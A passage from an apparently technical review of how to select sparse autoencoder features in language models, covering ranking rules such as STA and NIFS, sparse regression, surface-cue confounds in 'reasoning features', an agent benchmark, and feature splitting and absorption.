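| Gemma-2-9B, base | 60.0 | 79.9 | 83.5 | 67.6 | 68.5 | 65.1 |
| Gemma-2-9B, instruction-tuned | 83.9 | 95.1 | 97.6 | 75.7 | 75.2 | 71.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 59.1 | 70.7 | 72.2 | 44.0 | 44.4 | 39.4 |

STA beats the mean difference by 1.5 to 3.6 points on safety but loses 3.5 to 5 points on mathematics. It may just have a stronger steering effect, even with vectors of equal length. Testing this would require comparing the methods at strengths that lower mathematics scores equally.

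Liu and colleagues compared four selection rules, of which only STA used both differences. STA ranked first on sentiment in Gemma-2-2B but last in Llama-2-7B, and it did not lead on detoxification in either model. Requiring both differences is a sensible precaution against odd features, but there is little evidence that it generally selects better ones.

### Adding features with similar directions

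Once a method has ranked the features, someone still has to decide how many to use. Liu and colleagues varied the number from 100 to 1,500. Steering success typically rose quickly and then levelled off or fell, so the lower-ranked features added little or made steering worse.

They also tested whether the top 100 features are the best 100. They made 32 alternative sets, each with the top 50 features and 50 picked at random from those ranked 50 to 150. Some of these sets steered Gemma-2-2B better than the original 100.

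That isn't surprising and doesn't prove much by itself. If the mixtures were no better on average than the top 100, about half would still do better by chance, and the best of 32 would typically be about two standard deviations above their average. A stronger test would measure the winning mixtures again on new prompts.

Liu and colleagues suspect feature splitting, which can leave several similar features with very different scores. Their remedy, Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection (NIFS), can be added to any ranking. To select $k$ features, it works as follows:

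1. Take the top $2k$ features as a pool.
2. Start with the highest-ranked feature and make it a core feature.
3. Add its $\beta$ nearest neighbours from the pool, measured by the cosine similarity of their decoder directions.
4. Move down the ranking and repeat until there are $k$ features in total.
5. Multiply each neighbour's steering weight by its highest cosine similarity to any core feature.

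With $k = 100$, $\beta = 3$ and no shared neighbours, this gives 25 core features and 75 neighbours. A feature ranked 180th may replace one ranked 60th because it resembles a core feature. If its cosine similarity to that core feature is 0.3, the replacement gets 30% of its usual weight.

The table shows the success rates before and after adding NIFS:

| Ranking | Llama-2-7B, sentiment | Llama-2-7B, detoxification | Gemma-2-2B, sentiment | Gemma-2-2B, detoxification |
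|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | 59.7 → 62.7 | 80.8 → 85.3 | 46.9 → 47.5 | 73.8 → 73.8 |
| Frequency difference | 47.4 → 48.7 | 73.1 → 74.6 | 47.6 → 48.4 | 72.9 → 73.3 |
| STA | 45.1 → 47.3 | 72.3 → 74.5 | 50.0 → 50.5 | 73.7 → 74.4 |
| Mutual information | 65.6 → 66.9 | 76.6 → 77.8 | 44.4 → 46.4 | 71.3 → 75.5 |

NIFS did better in all 24 comparisons, which include a third task, knowledge conflicts, but the median gain was only 1.2 points. In Gemma-2-2B, eight of the twelve gains were below one point. On the larger Gemma-3-12B, NIFS did better in eleven of twelve comparisons, with an average gain of about one point. NIFS also has an extra setting, the number of neighbours, which Liu and colleagues tuned for each task.

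The neighbours seem to matter. In a separate comparison on detoxification, averaged over the four rankings, the ordinary top $k$ scored 68.6 and NIFS scored 69.9. Replacing the neighbours with random features from the pool lowered the NIFS score to 66.4, and using only the core features lowered it to 65.7. The drop with random features also indicates that the original ranking contains useful information, though the experiment with random mixtures might suggest otherwise.

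It is less clear that the neighbours are split parts of the same concept. One core feature for detoxification is described as "expressions of strong frustration or anger", and one of its neighbours, with a cosine similarity of 0.20, is about profanity. Another core feature is about differing perspectives in relationships, and one of its neighbours, with a similarity of 0.44, is about technical errors in programming. The weighting step would give the programming feature more than twice the share of its usual weight that it would give the profanity feature. The descriptions may be wrong, but cosine similarity is at best a rough guide to shared meaning.

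The method also can't find group members that point in different directions. The firing patterns that Bhalla and colleagues used are more promising for finding these.

### Fitting all the weights together

Scoring features separately ignores how much they overlap. Sparse regression avoids this by training one probe on all the feature values at once, with a penalty that sets most of the weights to zero. The features with non-zero weights are the selection. A common version, the elastic net, combines two penalties. With $y_j = 1$ for positive examples and $y_j = -1$ for negative ones, it solves

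$$\min_{\beta,\,c}\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \log\!\left(1 + e^{-y_j(\beta \cdot \mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x}_j) - c)}\right) + \lambda\left[\rho\,\lVert\beta\rVert_1 + \frac{1-\rho}{2}\,\lVert\beta\rVert_2^2\right]$$

The first part is small when the probe puts examples on the right side of the threshold $c$. The setting $\lambda$ controls the strength of the penalties, and $\rho$ controls the balance between them. The L1 penalty, the sum of the absolute weights, makes some weights zero. The squared penalty affects the weights of features that carry the same information.

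Suppose two baseball features always have the same value, and the probe needs a total weight of 2 on them. The L1 penalty is 2 whether one feature gets all the weight or each gets a weight of 1, so with L1 alone the choice between these options is arbitrary. The elastic net also penalizes the sum of squared weights, which is 4 in the first case and 2 in the second, so it splits the weight equally and keeps both features. This helps find all the parts of a split concept, while L1 alone suits someone who wants the shortest list.

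Both forward selection and a joint fit can find features that are useful mainly in combination, such as the American and sport features, but only the joint fit adjusts all the weights at once.

A penalty on the size of a probe's weights favours features with large values, because a feature with values around 500 needs a weight only a hundredth as large as one with values around 5 to have the same effect. Dividing each feature by its standard deviation removes this advantage. An SAE usually has far more features than there are labelled examples, so people often shortlist features with a simple score before fitting the probe. If they use all the examples for the shortlist, the examples held out for testing the probe have already influenced the choice, and the test will overstate how well the probe works. To avoid this, they need to make the shortlist again within each training split.

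Weights that detect baseball aren't necessarily good for steering. The probe might give a feature for other sports a negative weight, because that helps distinguish baseball from cricket. In a steering vector, that weight would push the model away from other sports without necessarily pushing it towards baseball. Liu and colleagues mention another approach, SAE-SSV, which shortlists features by how much their values differ between classes and then trains the steering vector itself on labelled data.

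### What an average can hide

In *Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders*, Kulkarni, Weng and colleagues add together two scores for each of 65,536 features in an SAE for an image model. One score measures how well the feature's firing matches a named concept, and the other measures whether turning the feature up makes a connected language model name that concept. Only 18.8% of the features were above average on both. The figure would be 17.0% if the two scores were unrelated, so a high score on one barely predicts a high score on the other.

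Kulkarni and colleagues use the sum of the two scores to discard the worst features. This makes sense because it keeps a feature that scores well on either criterion. The sum is riskier for choosing a feature that must meet both criteria, because a feature with scores of 0.9 and 0.1 has the same sum as one with 0.5 and 0.5.

Tan, He and colleagues (2026), in *SAEScientist-Bench*, average three scores to measure how well AI agents choose features. An agent gets a concept, such as Portuguese or tax filing, and an SAE for Gemma-2-9B with 131,072 features. It writes its own test texts, looks at which features fire on them, and submits one feature. There are 20 such tasks. Each comes with a reference feature chosen by experts, which the agent doesn't know. The three scores are:

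- Rank, which compares the feature's average place among all features on positive texts, $r_f$, with that of the reference feature, $r_{\text{exp}}$. It equals $100 \times 2r_{\text{exp}}/(r_f + r_{\text{exp}})$, so matching the reference gives 100.
- Activation, which is $100 \times (2\,\text{AUROC} - 1)$, or zero if that is negative.
- Steering, which measures how much more of the concept appears in the model's answers than without steering or with a random direction, on a scale from 0 to 100.

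Tan and colleagues tested ten agents, with three runs per task. These are some of the results:

| Agent | Rank | Activation | Steering | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert reference | 100.0 | 98.9 | 57.8 | 85.6 |
| Kimi K3 | 74.3 | 92.9 | 30.3 | 65.8 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 75.4 | 91.9 | 29.0 | 65.4 |
| Grok 4.6 | 67.2 | 90.1 | 31.5 | 62.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 51.7 | 90.0 | 30.2 | 57.3 |

The agents came close to the experts at finding features that separate a concept from similar texts, but their features steered only about half as well, partly because the search tool showed them activations but didn't let them test steering. The experts also had an advantage on the activation score because they used the evaluation texts to check their features.

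The agents caused some of the mistakes themselves. In one run, Claude Opus 5 submitted a feature for Portuguese that had fired more strongly on the English test sentence (4.5) than on the Portuguese one (3.8). The model tested the reference feature and then chose another in 27 of its 60 investigations. Kimi K3 looked at fewer than half as many candidates as Claude Opus 5 and did equally well, so testing more candidates didn't guarantee a better choice.

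The average gives the three scores equal weight, but the rank score has the most influence on the order of the agents because it varies by 28 points between the best and the worst, while the activation and steering scores vary by only about 10. Without the rank score, GPT-5.6 Sol is 1.5 points behind the leader instead of 8.5.

Whether that is fairer depends on the purpose. For Portuguese, GPT-5.6 Sol once submitted a feature that separated the texts perfectly and scored 89 for steering, against 85 for the reference. Its average score was only 64 because its rank score was 4. It ranked 643rd on average out of 131,072 features, while the reference ranked 13th. The low rank hardly matters for detecting or producing Portuguese, but it matters a great deal for describing the main features that represent Portuguese in the model.

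An average can also leave out something important. In the task on property listings, two competing features had steering scores of 90 and 94. The judge found 32.5% of the answers broken or badly repetitive with the first feature and 52.5% with the second, but the average doesn't include these rates.

Mixing different units causes a similar problem in the STA experiments. Wang, Xu and colleagues measure general ability by averaging two accuracies, in percent, with a fluency score of about 4. In Llama-3.1-8B, STA lowered mathematics accuracy by 4.6 points, about a tenth of its original value, but the average fell by only 1.5 points. Setting a minimum for each requirement before averaging prevents the average from masking such a loss.

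## When does a high score pick out a surface cue instead of the concept?

The highest-scoring feature may track wording, length or format instead of the concept if the positive and negative texts also differ in those ways.

Suppose the positives are 1,000 baseball posts from a forum and the negatives are 1,000 news articles on other subjects. A feature for first-person questions might fire on 95% of the posts and 5% of the articles, which gives it an AUROC of 0.95 if we record only whether it fires. A baseball feature that fires on 80% of the posts and 2% of the articles gets 0.89 and ranks below it. A significance test won't reveal the mistake, because the first feature really does fire more often on the posts. Held-out texts from the same two sources won't reveal it either.

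Researchers have studied this problem most closely for reasoning. They often look for "reasoning features" by comparing chain-of-thought text, in which a model writes out its steps, with ordinary text or direct answers. Chain-of-thought text also contains far more words and phrases like "wait" and "let me think" than the other text.

### Three requirements for a reasoning feature

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, set three requirements:

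- Reasoning specificity: the feature fires reliably on text that involves reasoning and much less on other text.
- Non-spurious correlation: it doesn't fire on other text just because that text contains phrases such as "therefore".
- Semantic invariance: its activation hardly changes when someone rewords a text but keeps the logic.

They compared reasoning text with text from the Pile, a large general text collection. The reasoning text came from s1K-1.1 (hard mathematics problems) and General Inquiry (questions on many subjects), both of which include reasoning. They cut each text to 64 tokens, took each feature's maximum activation, ranked the features by Cohen's $d$ (the standardised difference in means) and kept the top 100. The average $d$ of these 100 features was between 0.68 and 1.04 in the 14 main combinations of model, layer and reasoning collection.

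For one configuration, they also ranked features by AUROC and by the ratio of firing frequencies. The three lists overlapped substantially, and the candidates did equally badly in the tests below, so changing the score doesn't help much when the data cause the problem.

The two reasoning collections, however, shared only 11 to 32 of their top 100 features in the same layer of the same Gemma 3 model. A feature for reasoning in general should rank highly on both.

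### Inserting a few words

To test the second requirement, Ma and colleagues found the tokens and short phrases on which each candidate was most active in reasoning text, and inserted a few of them into 500 non-reasoning texts. They tried eight methods, such as putting three tokens at the start, scattering them through the text, or adding two two-word phrases. For each method they computed Cohen's $d$ between the texts with and without the insertion, and they classified the feature by the largest effect:

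| Class | Largest effect | Share of the 1,400 main candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Token-driven | $d \ge 0.8$, $p < 0.01$ | 44% |
| Partially token-driven | $0.5 \le d < 0.8$, $p < 0.01$ | 12% |
| Weakly token-driven | $0.2 \le d < 0.5$, $p < 0.05$ | 18% |
| Context-dependent | $d < 0.2$ or $p \ge 0.05$ | 26% |

In each of the 22 configurations that Ma and colleagues tested, between 43% and 96% of candidates fell into one of the first three classes. They give the range as 45–90%, but some of the eight configurations in their appendices fall outside it. The strength of the response also varied a lot between models. In Gemma-2-2B, only 1–2% of candidates were fully token-driven.

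Taking the largest of eight effects isn't a serious flaw here, because with 500 texts in each condition, a feature that doesn't respond to the insertions would reach a $d$ of 0.2 by chance less than 1% of the time. But a feature that does respond may respond much more weakly than it does to reasoning text. In one layer of Gemma-3-12B, insertion raised the candidates' mean activation from 417 to 550, close to the 558 on reasoning text. A few features with huge values dominate that mean. The median rose only from 26 to 69, about a third of the way to the 144 on reasoning text.

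The test suits reasoning because adding "wait" to a recipe doesn't turn the recipe into reasoning. It wouldn't suit baseball, because a recipe with "pitcher", "inning" and "shortstop" added does mention baseball, so a good baseball feature should fire on it.

### Counterexamples from a language model

A feature that ignores single words might still track a style of writing. Ma and colleagues therefore had Gemini 3 Pro look for counterexamples to up to 20 context-dependent features per configuration:

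1. Gemini reads the feature's top tokens and some texts on which it fires, and guesses what pattern it responds to.
2. It writes five non-reasoning texts with that pattern, and five paraphrases of reasoning texts on which the feature fires strongly.
3. A non-reasoning text counts as a false positive if the feature's activation exceeds half its maximum on reasoning text. A paraphrase counts as a false negative if the activation stays below 5% of that maximum.
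4. The process repeats for up to ten rounds, or until there are three counterexamples of each kind.
5. Gemini then decides, from all the evidence, whether the feature represents reasoning.

None of the 248 features from the main configurations passed, and neither did any in the 126 further tests from the appendices.

Feature 1123 of a Gemma-3-4B SAE is a typical example of a feature that tracks a surface cue. It fires when a writer narrates a plan in the first person, such as when working out how many of seven stickers Jane has left after giving four away. One false positive is a first-person account of stocking a break room with coffee, full of words like "comprehensively" and "thoroughly". One false negative is a solution to the same sticker problem written in impersonal sentences.

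Some of the other counterexamples are less convincing. In another text on which feature 1123 fires, the writer considers which areas of AI are advancing. The paraphrase drops this deliberation and just states that generative AI is advancing quickly, so it may be correct that the feature doesn't fire on it. In a false positive for a different feature, 14872, someone works out which board is the bottom of a bookshelf by looking for pre-drilled holes, which looks like reasoning.

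The test also shows that a feature can fail but doesn't measure how often it does. Gemini gets up to 50 attempts at each kind of counterexample and needs three, so a feature could fail the test and still be right on most texts that people write.

A bigger limitation is that the study found all its candidate features through the kind of comparison it criticises. If features for typical phrases outrank reasoning features, as the question feature outranked the baseball feature above, they could fill the top 100 and leave a better reasoning feature at rank 300 untested. The results are therefore strong evidence against selecting reasoning features this way, but much weaker evidence that the SAEs have no such features.

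A follow-up, *Measuring Semantic Abstractness of SAE Features via Nonlocality* (Lin, Sondhi and Qi, 2026), describes a check that needs no rewritten texts. It uses gradients to measure how strongly each earlier token influences a feature's activation, scales these influences to shares $p_t$ that add up to 1, and computes their entropy, $-\sum_t p_t \log_2 p_t$. The entropy is 0 if one token has all the influence and 7 bits if 128 tokens share it equally. In random pairs of one token-level and one contextual reasoning feature, the contextual one had the higher entropy 73–84% of the time. Entropy can therefore help sort candidates, but it can't settle an individual case. A feature for a writing style could also draw on many tokens and so have high entropy.

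### Why a sparsity penalty may favour cues

Ma and colleagues also give a mathematical reason to expect features for cues. They model an activation on reasoning text as the sum of a fixed cue and a part that varies from text to text:

$$\mathbf{h} = a\,\mathbf{v}_1 + b\,\mathbf{g}$$

Here $\mathbf{v}_1$ is the direction of the cue, such as the word "wait", and $a$ is its strength. The vector $\mathbf{g}$ is random, with an average squared length of 1 spread evenly over $k-1$ other directions, and $b$ scales it. All $k$ directions are perpendicular, and the SAE already has a decoder direction for each. The coefficients on these directions minimise the usual SAE loss, with an L1 penalty weighted by $\lambda$.

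Because the directions are perpendicular, the penalty acts on each one separately. It shrinks every coefficient by $\lambda/2$ and sets any coefficient smaller than that to zero. The cue keeps $a - \lambda/2$. The varying part has a typical size of only $b/\sqrt{k-1}$ in each direction, so the more directions it covers, the more of it falls below the cut-off. The theorem states that the expected squared length of what remains is at most

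$$b^2\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\;\frac{e^{-u^2/2}}{u}, \qquad u = \frac{\lambda\sqrt{k-1}}{2b}$$

Suppose $a = b = 1$ and $\lambda = 0.4$. The cue keeps 80% of its length, or 64% of its squared length. The varying part starts with the same squared length on average, but keeps 50% of it when it covers 4 directions, 15% when it covers 25 and about 1% when it covers 100.

A similar result holds for Top-K. The code can keep at most a share $\frac{K}{k-1}\left(2\ln(2(k-1)) + 2\right)$ of the varying part's squared length. With $K = 10$ and 1,000 directions, this limit is 17%.

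The model leaves out training. A real SAE learns its directions, which are not perpendicular, and a few of them might capture common patterns in the varying part. Real variation between reasoning texts is also unlikely to be spread evenly. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that the model is simplified and use it mainly to motivate their tests.

A deeper limitation is that the mathematics does not require $\mathbf{v}_1$ to be a word or a phrase. If a language model had one stable direction for reasoning itself, that direction could take the place of $\mathbf{v}_1$, and the penalty would keep it. The theorem explains why SAEs would learn cues if cues were all that reasoning texts had in common, but experiments are needed to test whether these texts share anything else.

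### The case for reasoning features

Galichin, Dontsov and colleagues (2026), in *I Have Covered All the Bases Here*, make the most detailed case that SAEs do have reasoning features. They studied a Llama model with 8 billion parameters whose developers had fine-tuned it on the output of DeepSeek-R1, a model that writes long chains of thought. They first chose ten words that signal hesitation, reflection or exploration and that DeepSeek-R1 writes much more often than the authors of standard solutions do. Their ReasonScore then looks for features that are most active around those words:

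$$\text{ReasonScore}_i = \frac{\mu_i^{\text{near}}}{\sum_j \mu_j^{\text{near}}}\,H_i^{\,0.7} \;-\; \frac{\mu_i^{\text{far}}}{\sum_j \mu_j^{\text{far}}}$$

$\mu_i^{\text{near}}$ is the feature's average activation on tokens from two before one of the ten words to three after it, and $\mu_i^{\text{far}}$ is its average activation on all other tokens. $H_i$ measures how evenly the feature's activation is spread over the ten words. The factor $H_i^{0.7}$ is 0 for a feature that fires near only one of them, 0.43 for an even split between two, and 1 for an even split among all ten. The factor excludes a feature for "wait" alone, but a feature for hesitant phrasing in general could still get a top score.

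Galichin and colleagues took the 200 features with the highest scores, read texts on which they fire and kept 46. They steered with each of these on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, and chose the nine that helped most, plus one that shortened the reasoning. They then tested these ten on three benchmarks. These are the accuracies for some of them, using the majority vote of four answers:

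| Feature turned up | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3 | 93.2 | 50.0 |
| 61104 | 66.7 | 95.0 | 53.0 |
| 4395 | 56.7 | 95.4 | 52.0 |
| 16778 | 56.7 | 94.0 | 51.0 |
| 3942 | 56.7 | 93.0 | 46.5 |

The largest gain, 13.4 points on AIME, amounts to four of 30 competition problems. The MATH-500 gains are probably too high, because the features were chosen partly by using the same problems. Lin and colleagues also steered this model on MATH-500, where features with high nonlocality raised accuracy by 4.6 points, features with low nonlocality by 3.8, and random features by 3.6. Much of the benefit may therefore come from steering itself rather than from the choice of feature.

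When Ma and colleagues steered Gemma-3-12B with each of their own top three features, accuracy on GPQA fell from 37.9% to 13.6%, 20.2% and 33.3%. This doesn't refute the gains above, because their experiment used a different model and selection rule, and only one steering strength.

Even a reliable gain from steering wouldn't prove that a feature represents reasoning, because the gain can come from a single word. For example, steering might make the model write "wait" and then check its work. Longer reasoning can't fully explain any gain from feature 61104, since steering it made the reasoning slightly shorter on all three benchmarks, but a well-placed "wait" might help without adding length.

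Galichin and colleagues also checked when the 46 features appear. They trained an SAE on the original Llama model with general text, then fine-tuned the SAE on reasoning text, on activations from the reasoning model, or on both. They counted a feature as present if some decoder direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to it. None of the 46 were present at the start, and 4% appeared with reasoning text alone. With both the reasoning model and reasoning text, 51–60% appeared, depending on the order. Since the text is the same for both models, these features reflect something that changed in the model. That could be reasoning or a new tendency to write "wait" at certain points.

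Ma and colleagues used the same SAE, and 77% of their candidates from s1K and 59% of those from General Inquiry responded to inserted words. But they selected candidates by Cohen's $d$, so we can't infer from these figures how many of the 46 would respond.

Whether a feature tracks the concept or a surface cue matters less to someone who only wants to control the model. *Controllable LLM Reasoning via Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) keeps only features whose decoder directions promote the keywords of a reasoning strategy, which removes about 99% of the candidates. It then ranks the remaining features by how well they steer the model on a small validation set. A feature that works through a keyword is acceptable for this purpose as long as the model follows the strategy.

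### Could a narrower feature or a group pass?

The three requirements are very hard for a single feature to meet. Reasoning includes deduction, planning and backtracking, and a model may have no single representation that covers them all. A feature that detected backtracking perfectly would still miss most deductions, so it would fail the test for reasoning. Features for simpler concepts can be stable under paraphrase. In *From Correlation to Cause* (2026), ten features for people's names fired on every paraphrased prompt, although a paraphrase normally keeps the name.

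Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Token Scale*, tested features for five narrower kinds of reasoning. They trained some SAEs on single tokens, as usual, and others on the average activation over a chunk of 32 to 512 tokens. For each kind of reasoning, they selected one feature per SAE and set its threshold so that it fired on at most 5% of ordinary documents. They had a language model rewrite 100 held-out passages to keep the reasoning but remove its typical words. The best chunk-level feature detected 66% of the rewritten backtracking passages, while the feature from each token-level SAE detected less than 5%.

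This is the best evidence so far that a single feature can track a kind of reasoning across different wordings. However, the rewriting put the token-level features at a disadvantage by removing words that activated them, and backtracking was a favourable case. An overall score averages the detection rate on passages without the typical words and the rejection rate on passages that have the words but no reasoning, so a feature that never fires would score 50%. Three chunk-level SAEs scored 59–64%, and the token-level ones scored 47% and 26%.

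Ma and colleagues explicitly leave open the other possibility, that a group of features represents reasoning. This would make sense if reasoning varies in many directions. *Step-Level Sparse Autoencoder for Reasoning Process Interpretation* (2026) trained a small neural network on all the feature values for a reasoning step to predict whether the step was correct or logical. The network was at least 10% more accurate than always guessing the more common answer. In *How Does Chain of Thought Think?*, Chen, Plaat and van Stein copied a small set of features from runs in which a model reasoned step by step into runs in which it didn't. This made the correct answer more likely.

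Neither result rules out surface cues. A network with access to thousands of features can pick up length and phrasing, and copied features might encode the format of a worked solution. A group can also depend on a single member. In one of the two modes that *Thinking vs. NoThinking* (2026) compares, one of the top 20 features accounted for 82–100% of the most strongly activating tokens, depending on problem difficulty. A group therefore has to pass the same tests as a single feature, using its combined score instead of one activation.

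### Building better negatives

A useful check before ranking any features is how well a classifier can separate the two sets without the language model's activations. Nagilla, Manta and colleagues (2026) did this in *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound* for "good" and "bad" reasoning, defined by the reward each solution earned in training. Some features of their SAE separated the two sets clearly. But the good solutions had a median length of 1,211 words, against 453 for the bad ones, and 99% of them put the final answer in a box, against 69%. A simple word-frequency classifier reached an AUROC of 0.75 on held-out texts. Features selected on these sets may just indicate that a solution is complete.

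The easiest improvement is to take positives and negatives from the same source. If both come from the baseball fan's forum, the question feature fires on 95% of each and its AUROC drops to 0.50, while the baseball feature can keep its 0.89. The positives and negatives also need to match in length and format. Other researchers had selected features by comparing plain harmful requests with the same kind of request inside a jailbreak, a text designed to get round a model's safeguards. Lin and colleagues examined those features and found that most of the ones that worked best against jailbreaks tracked position in the text, not harmful intent.

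For a concept with typical wording, the best negatives contain that wording without the concept. Together with positives that lack the wording, they complete a set of four:

| | With the cue "wait" | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Backtracking | "Wait, that sum is wrong, so I'll redo it." | "The bridge was shut, so they turned round and took the ferry." |
| No backtracking | "Please wait at the front desk." | "The shop opens at nine." |

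Most ordinary datasets contain mainly the top-left and bottom-right kinds, on which a feature for "wait" and a feature for backtracking behave alike. With equal numbers of all four kinds, the "wait" feature has an AUROC of 0.50. The same test works when the concept is itself a style. *PSF-Med* (2026) studied a feature in a medical model that reached 280–386 on formal questions and stayed below 50 on casual ones. The feature could still be low on casual questions containing the word "evidence" and high on formal questions without it, so it wasn't just detecting that word.

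A language model can write the two rarer kinds of example. For the negatives, Wang, Yang and colleagues asked for a new passage that kept the original's topic, people, setting and length and used words that had activated the token-level features, but described different events and had no trace of the reasoning. For the positives, they asked for the same reasoning and broad topic with new people and sentence structures, and banned the cue words and their close equivalents. They rejected failed rewrites before measuring any activations. This check matters because a rewrite can lose the reasoning, as the paraphrase without deliberation did. For baseball, the negatives could include a pitcher of water, a bat in a cave and a company that "hit a home run", but not words such as "shortstop", which themselves imply baseball.

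The examples should also cover several domains. For backtracking, these could be mathematics, travel and cooking. If features are then ranked by their lowest score across domains, as Ferrando and colleagues did for known and unknown names, a feature that depends on the vocabulary of one subject will rank low.

These examples are most useful for ranking all the features again, since testing only the old top 100 can't recover a feature that the first ranking missed. The new ranking may still favour features that respond to quirks of the model that wrote the examples, so the final check should use new texts, preferably written by a different model or by people.

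## Why do chosen features miss part of a concept or match a different one?

Good examples of a concept can't make up for a missing feature. SAEs are trained to reconstruct activations using few features, which doesn't always produce one feature per concept. Sometimes a broad concept is split across several narrow features, or a broad feature exists but doesn't activate where a narrower one can represent the same information. A feature can also represent a related concept that nobody thought to label.

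### Feature splitting

*Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) uses punctuation marks to illustrate feature splitting. A small SAE may have one feature for all punctuation marks, while a larger one may have separate features for commas, full stops and question marks, but no general feature.

Suppose the language model represents a comma as $\mathbf{p} + \mathbf{c}$, where $\mathbf{p}$ stands for punctuation in general and $\mathbf{c}$ for what is specific to commas, and the two are perpendicular vectors of length 1. If the autoencoder has a general feature along $\mathbf{p}$ and a comma feature along $\mathbf{c}$, both fire on a comma with a value of 1. A single comma feature along $\mathbf{p} + \mathbf{c}$ can reconstruct the same activation alone, with a value of 1.41. This reduces the sum of the feature values from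 2 to 1.41 and the number of firing features from 2 to 1, so both common measures of sparsity favour the single comma feature.

If a dataset has 500 commas, 400 full stops and 100 question marks, the comma feature has a precision of 1.00 for punctuation but a recall of 0.50. Grouping the three features, and counting the group as active when any of them fires, raises the recall to 1.00. The split features are fairly easy to find because their directions all contain $\mathbf{p}$, so any two have a cosine similarity of 0.5. Neighbour-integrated selection relies on this kind of similarity.

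Splitting becomes more common as SAEs grow. Bussmann and colleagues cite earlier work that compared an SAE with one twice its size. Only a third of the larger SAE's features represented new concepts. The rest represented much the same concepts as the smaller SAE's features, but more sparsely.

### Feature absorption

Feature absorption is harder to notice because the general feature still exists but doesn't fire on some examples of the concept. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) introduced the term. Its main example is a feature that fires on words starting with s but not on "short", which has its own feature.

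Let $\mathbf{p}$ now stand for "starts with s" and $\mathbf{c}$ for the word "short", so that the activation on "short" is $\mathbf{p} + \mathbf{c}$. Chanin and colleagues consider an SAE with these encoder rows and decoder directions:

$$\mathbf{w}_1 = \mathbf{p} - \delta\,\mathbf{c}, \quad \mathbf{d}_1 = \mathbf{p}, \qquad \mathbf{w}_2 = \mathbf{c}, \quad \mathbf{d}_2 = \mathbf{c} + \delta\,\mathbf{p}$$

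The number $\delta$ is the degree of absorption, from 0 to 1. On "short", the letter feature has the value $1 - \delta$ and the word feature has the value 1. Together they add $(1-\delta)\,\mathbf{p} + \mathbf{c} + \delta\,\mathbf{p}$, which equals $\mathbf{p} + \mathbf{c}$ for any $\delta$. The sum of the two values is $2 - \delta$, so the penalty is lowest at full absorption, when the letter feature has the value 0 and the word feature also represents the letter. Nothing changes on other words starting with s. The proof lets $\mathbf{d}_2$ grow longer as $\delta$ rises. If $\mathbf{d}_2$ must have length 1, the sum still falls, from 2 at $\delta = 0$ to 1.41 at $\delta = 1$.

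Suppose 1,000 tokens start with s, and 20 word features each fire on ten of them in place of the letter feature. The letter feature fires on the other 800 and on nothing else, so its precision is still 1.00 but its recall drops to 0.80. Someone who reads the texts on which it fires will see only words starting with s and have no reason to suspect that it misses the other 200.

Adding features also helps less than it does with splitting. Each word feature raises the recall of an "any" group by only 0.01, so the first one lifts F1 from 0.889 to 0.895. A rule that adds a feature only if F1 rises by more than 0.03 would reject all 20 word features.

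Chanin and colleagues confirmed the effect by training an SAE on four artificial features. The SAE recovered all four perfectly when they fired independently, but absorption appeared when one could fire only together with another. Absorption was often partial if the strength of the broad feature varied. In one example, the SAE's broad feature had a value of 1.00 when it fired alone and only 0.22 when the narrow one was also present. A firing threshold of 0.5 would remove false alarms but turn this weak response into a complete miss.

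### Measuring absorption with first letters

Measuring absorption in a real model requires a concept with reliable labels, and the first letter of a word is ideal. Chanin and colleagues gave Gemma-2-2B prompts with two solved examples, such as "tartan has the first letter: T", followed by a new word. They trained a probe for each letter on the activations at the new word, then looked for matching features in Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's SAEs for Gemma 2, using SAEs with about 16,000 or 65,000 features each.

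The feature whose encoder row was closest to the probe usually tracked the letter, but no SAE matched the probe's F1 score. Letter features tended to have high precision and low recall in very sparse SAEs, and low precision and high recall in dense ones.

The "short" example comes from a layer 3 SAE whose feature for s has an F1 of 0.81. On "short", that feature doesn't fire, but a feature for the word itself does. The word feature's direction has a cosine of only 0.12 with the probe for s, about a fifth of the letter feature's. But it fires about five times as strongly, so it adds a similar amount along the probe's direction. Removing the word feature lowered the model's score for the correct letter far more than removing any other feature. When Chanin and colleagues first took the probe's direction out of the word feature, removing the rest had no significant effect, which indicates that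 the word feature carries the first-letter information.

They measure the absorption rate for a letter as follows:

1. Find the letter's main feature, and add others as long as each raises the F1 of a small probe by more than 0.03. This catches split features, such as one for capital L and one for lowercase l.
2. Collect the tokens that the full probe classifies correctly but on which none of these features fires.
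3. For each token, estimate how much removing each feature would lower the model's score for the correct letter.
4. Count the token as absorbed if the feature with the largest effect has a cosine above 0.025 with the probe, and its effect exceeds the runner-up's by at least 1.0.
5. Divide the number of absorbed tokens by the number that the probe classifies correctly.

Chanin and colleagues think this measure underestimates absorption because it leaves out partial absorption and cases where several features absorb the concept together. The measure also fails after layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B, because by then the model has copied the letter to a later position in the text.

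### Why a wider or sparser SAE absorbs more

Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, with higher rates in wider and sparser ones. Both patterns fit the explanation because a wider SAE has more features for individual words, and stronger sparsity pressure increases the benefit of turning off the letter feature.

Zhang and colleagues used a similar measure on 36 other SAEs for the same model. Averaged over the 26 letters, Top-K SAEs with about 65,000 features had absorption rates of 22–32% at an L0 of 20 to 40. Every Top-K SAE with an L0 of 160 or more had a rate of 2.4% or less.

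This doesn't mean that a dense SAE is the better choice. The table follows the main letter feature in the widest Top-K SAEs, averaged over letters, where a "narrower feature" is one with at least half of its tokens in the letter:

| | L0 of 40 | L0 of 160 | L0 of 640 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letter's tokens on which only a narrower feature fires | 35% | 4% | 0% |
| Chance that the letter feature fires when a narrower one does | 0.41 | 0.91 | 0.99 |
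| Precision of the letter feature | 0.80 | 0.42 | 0.16 |
| F1 of the letter feature | 0.39 | 0.55 | 0.19 |

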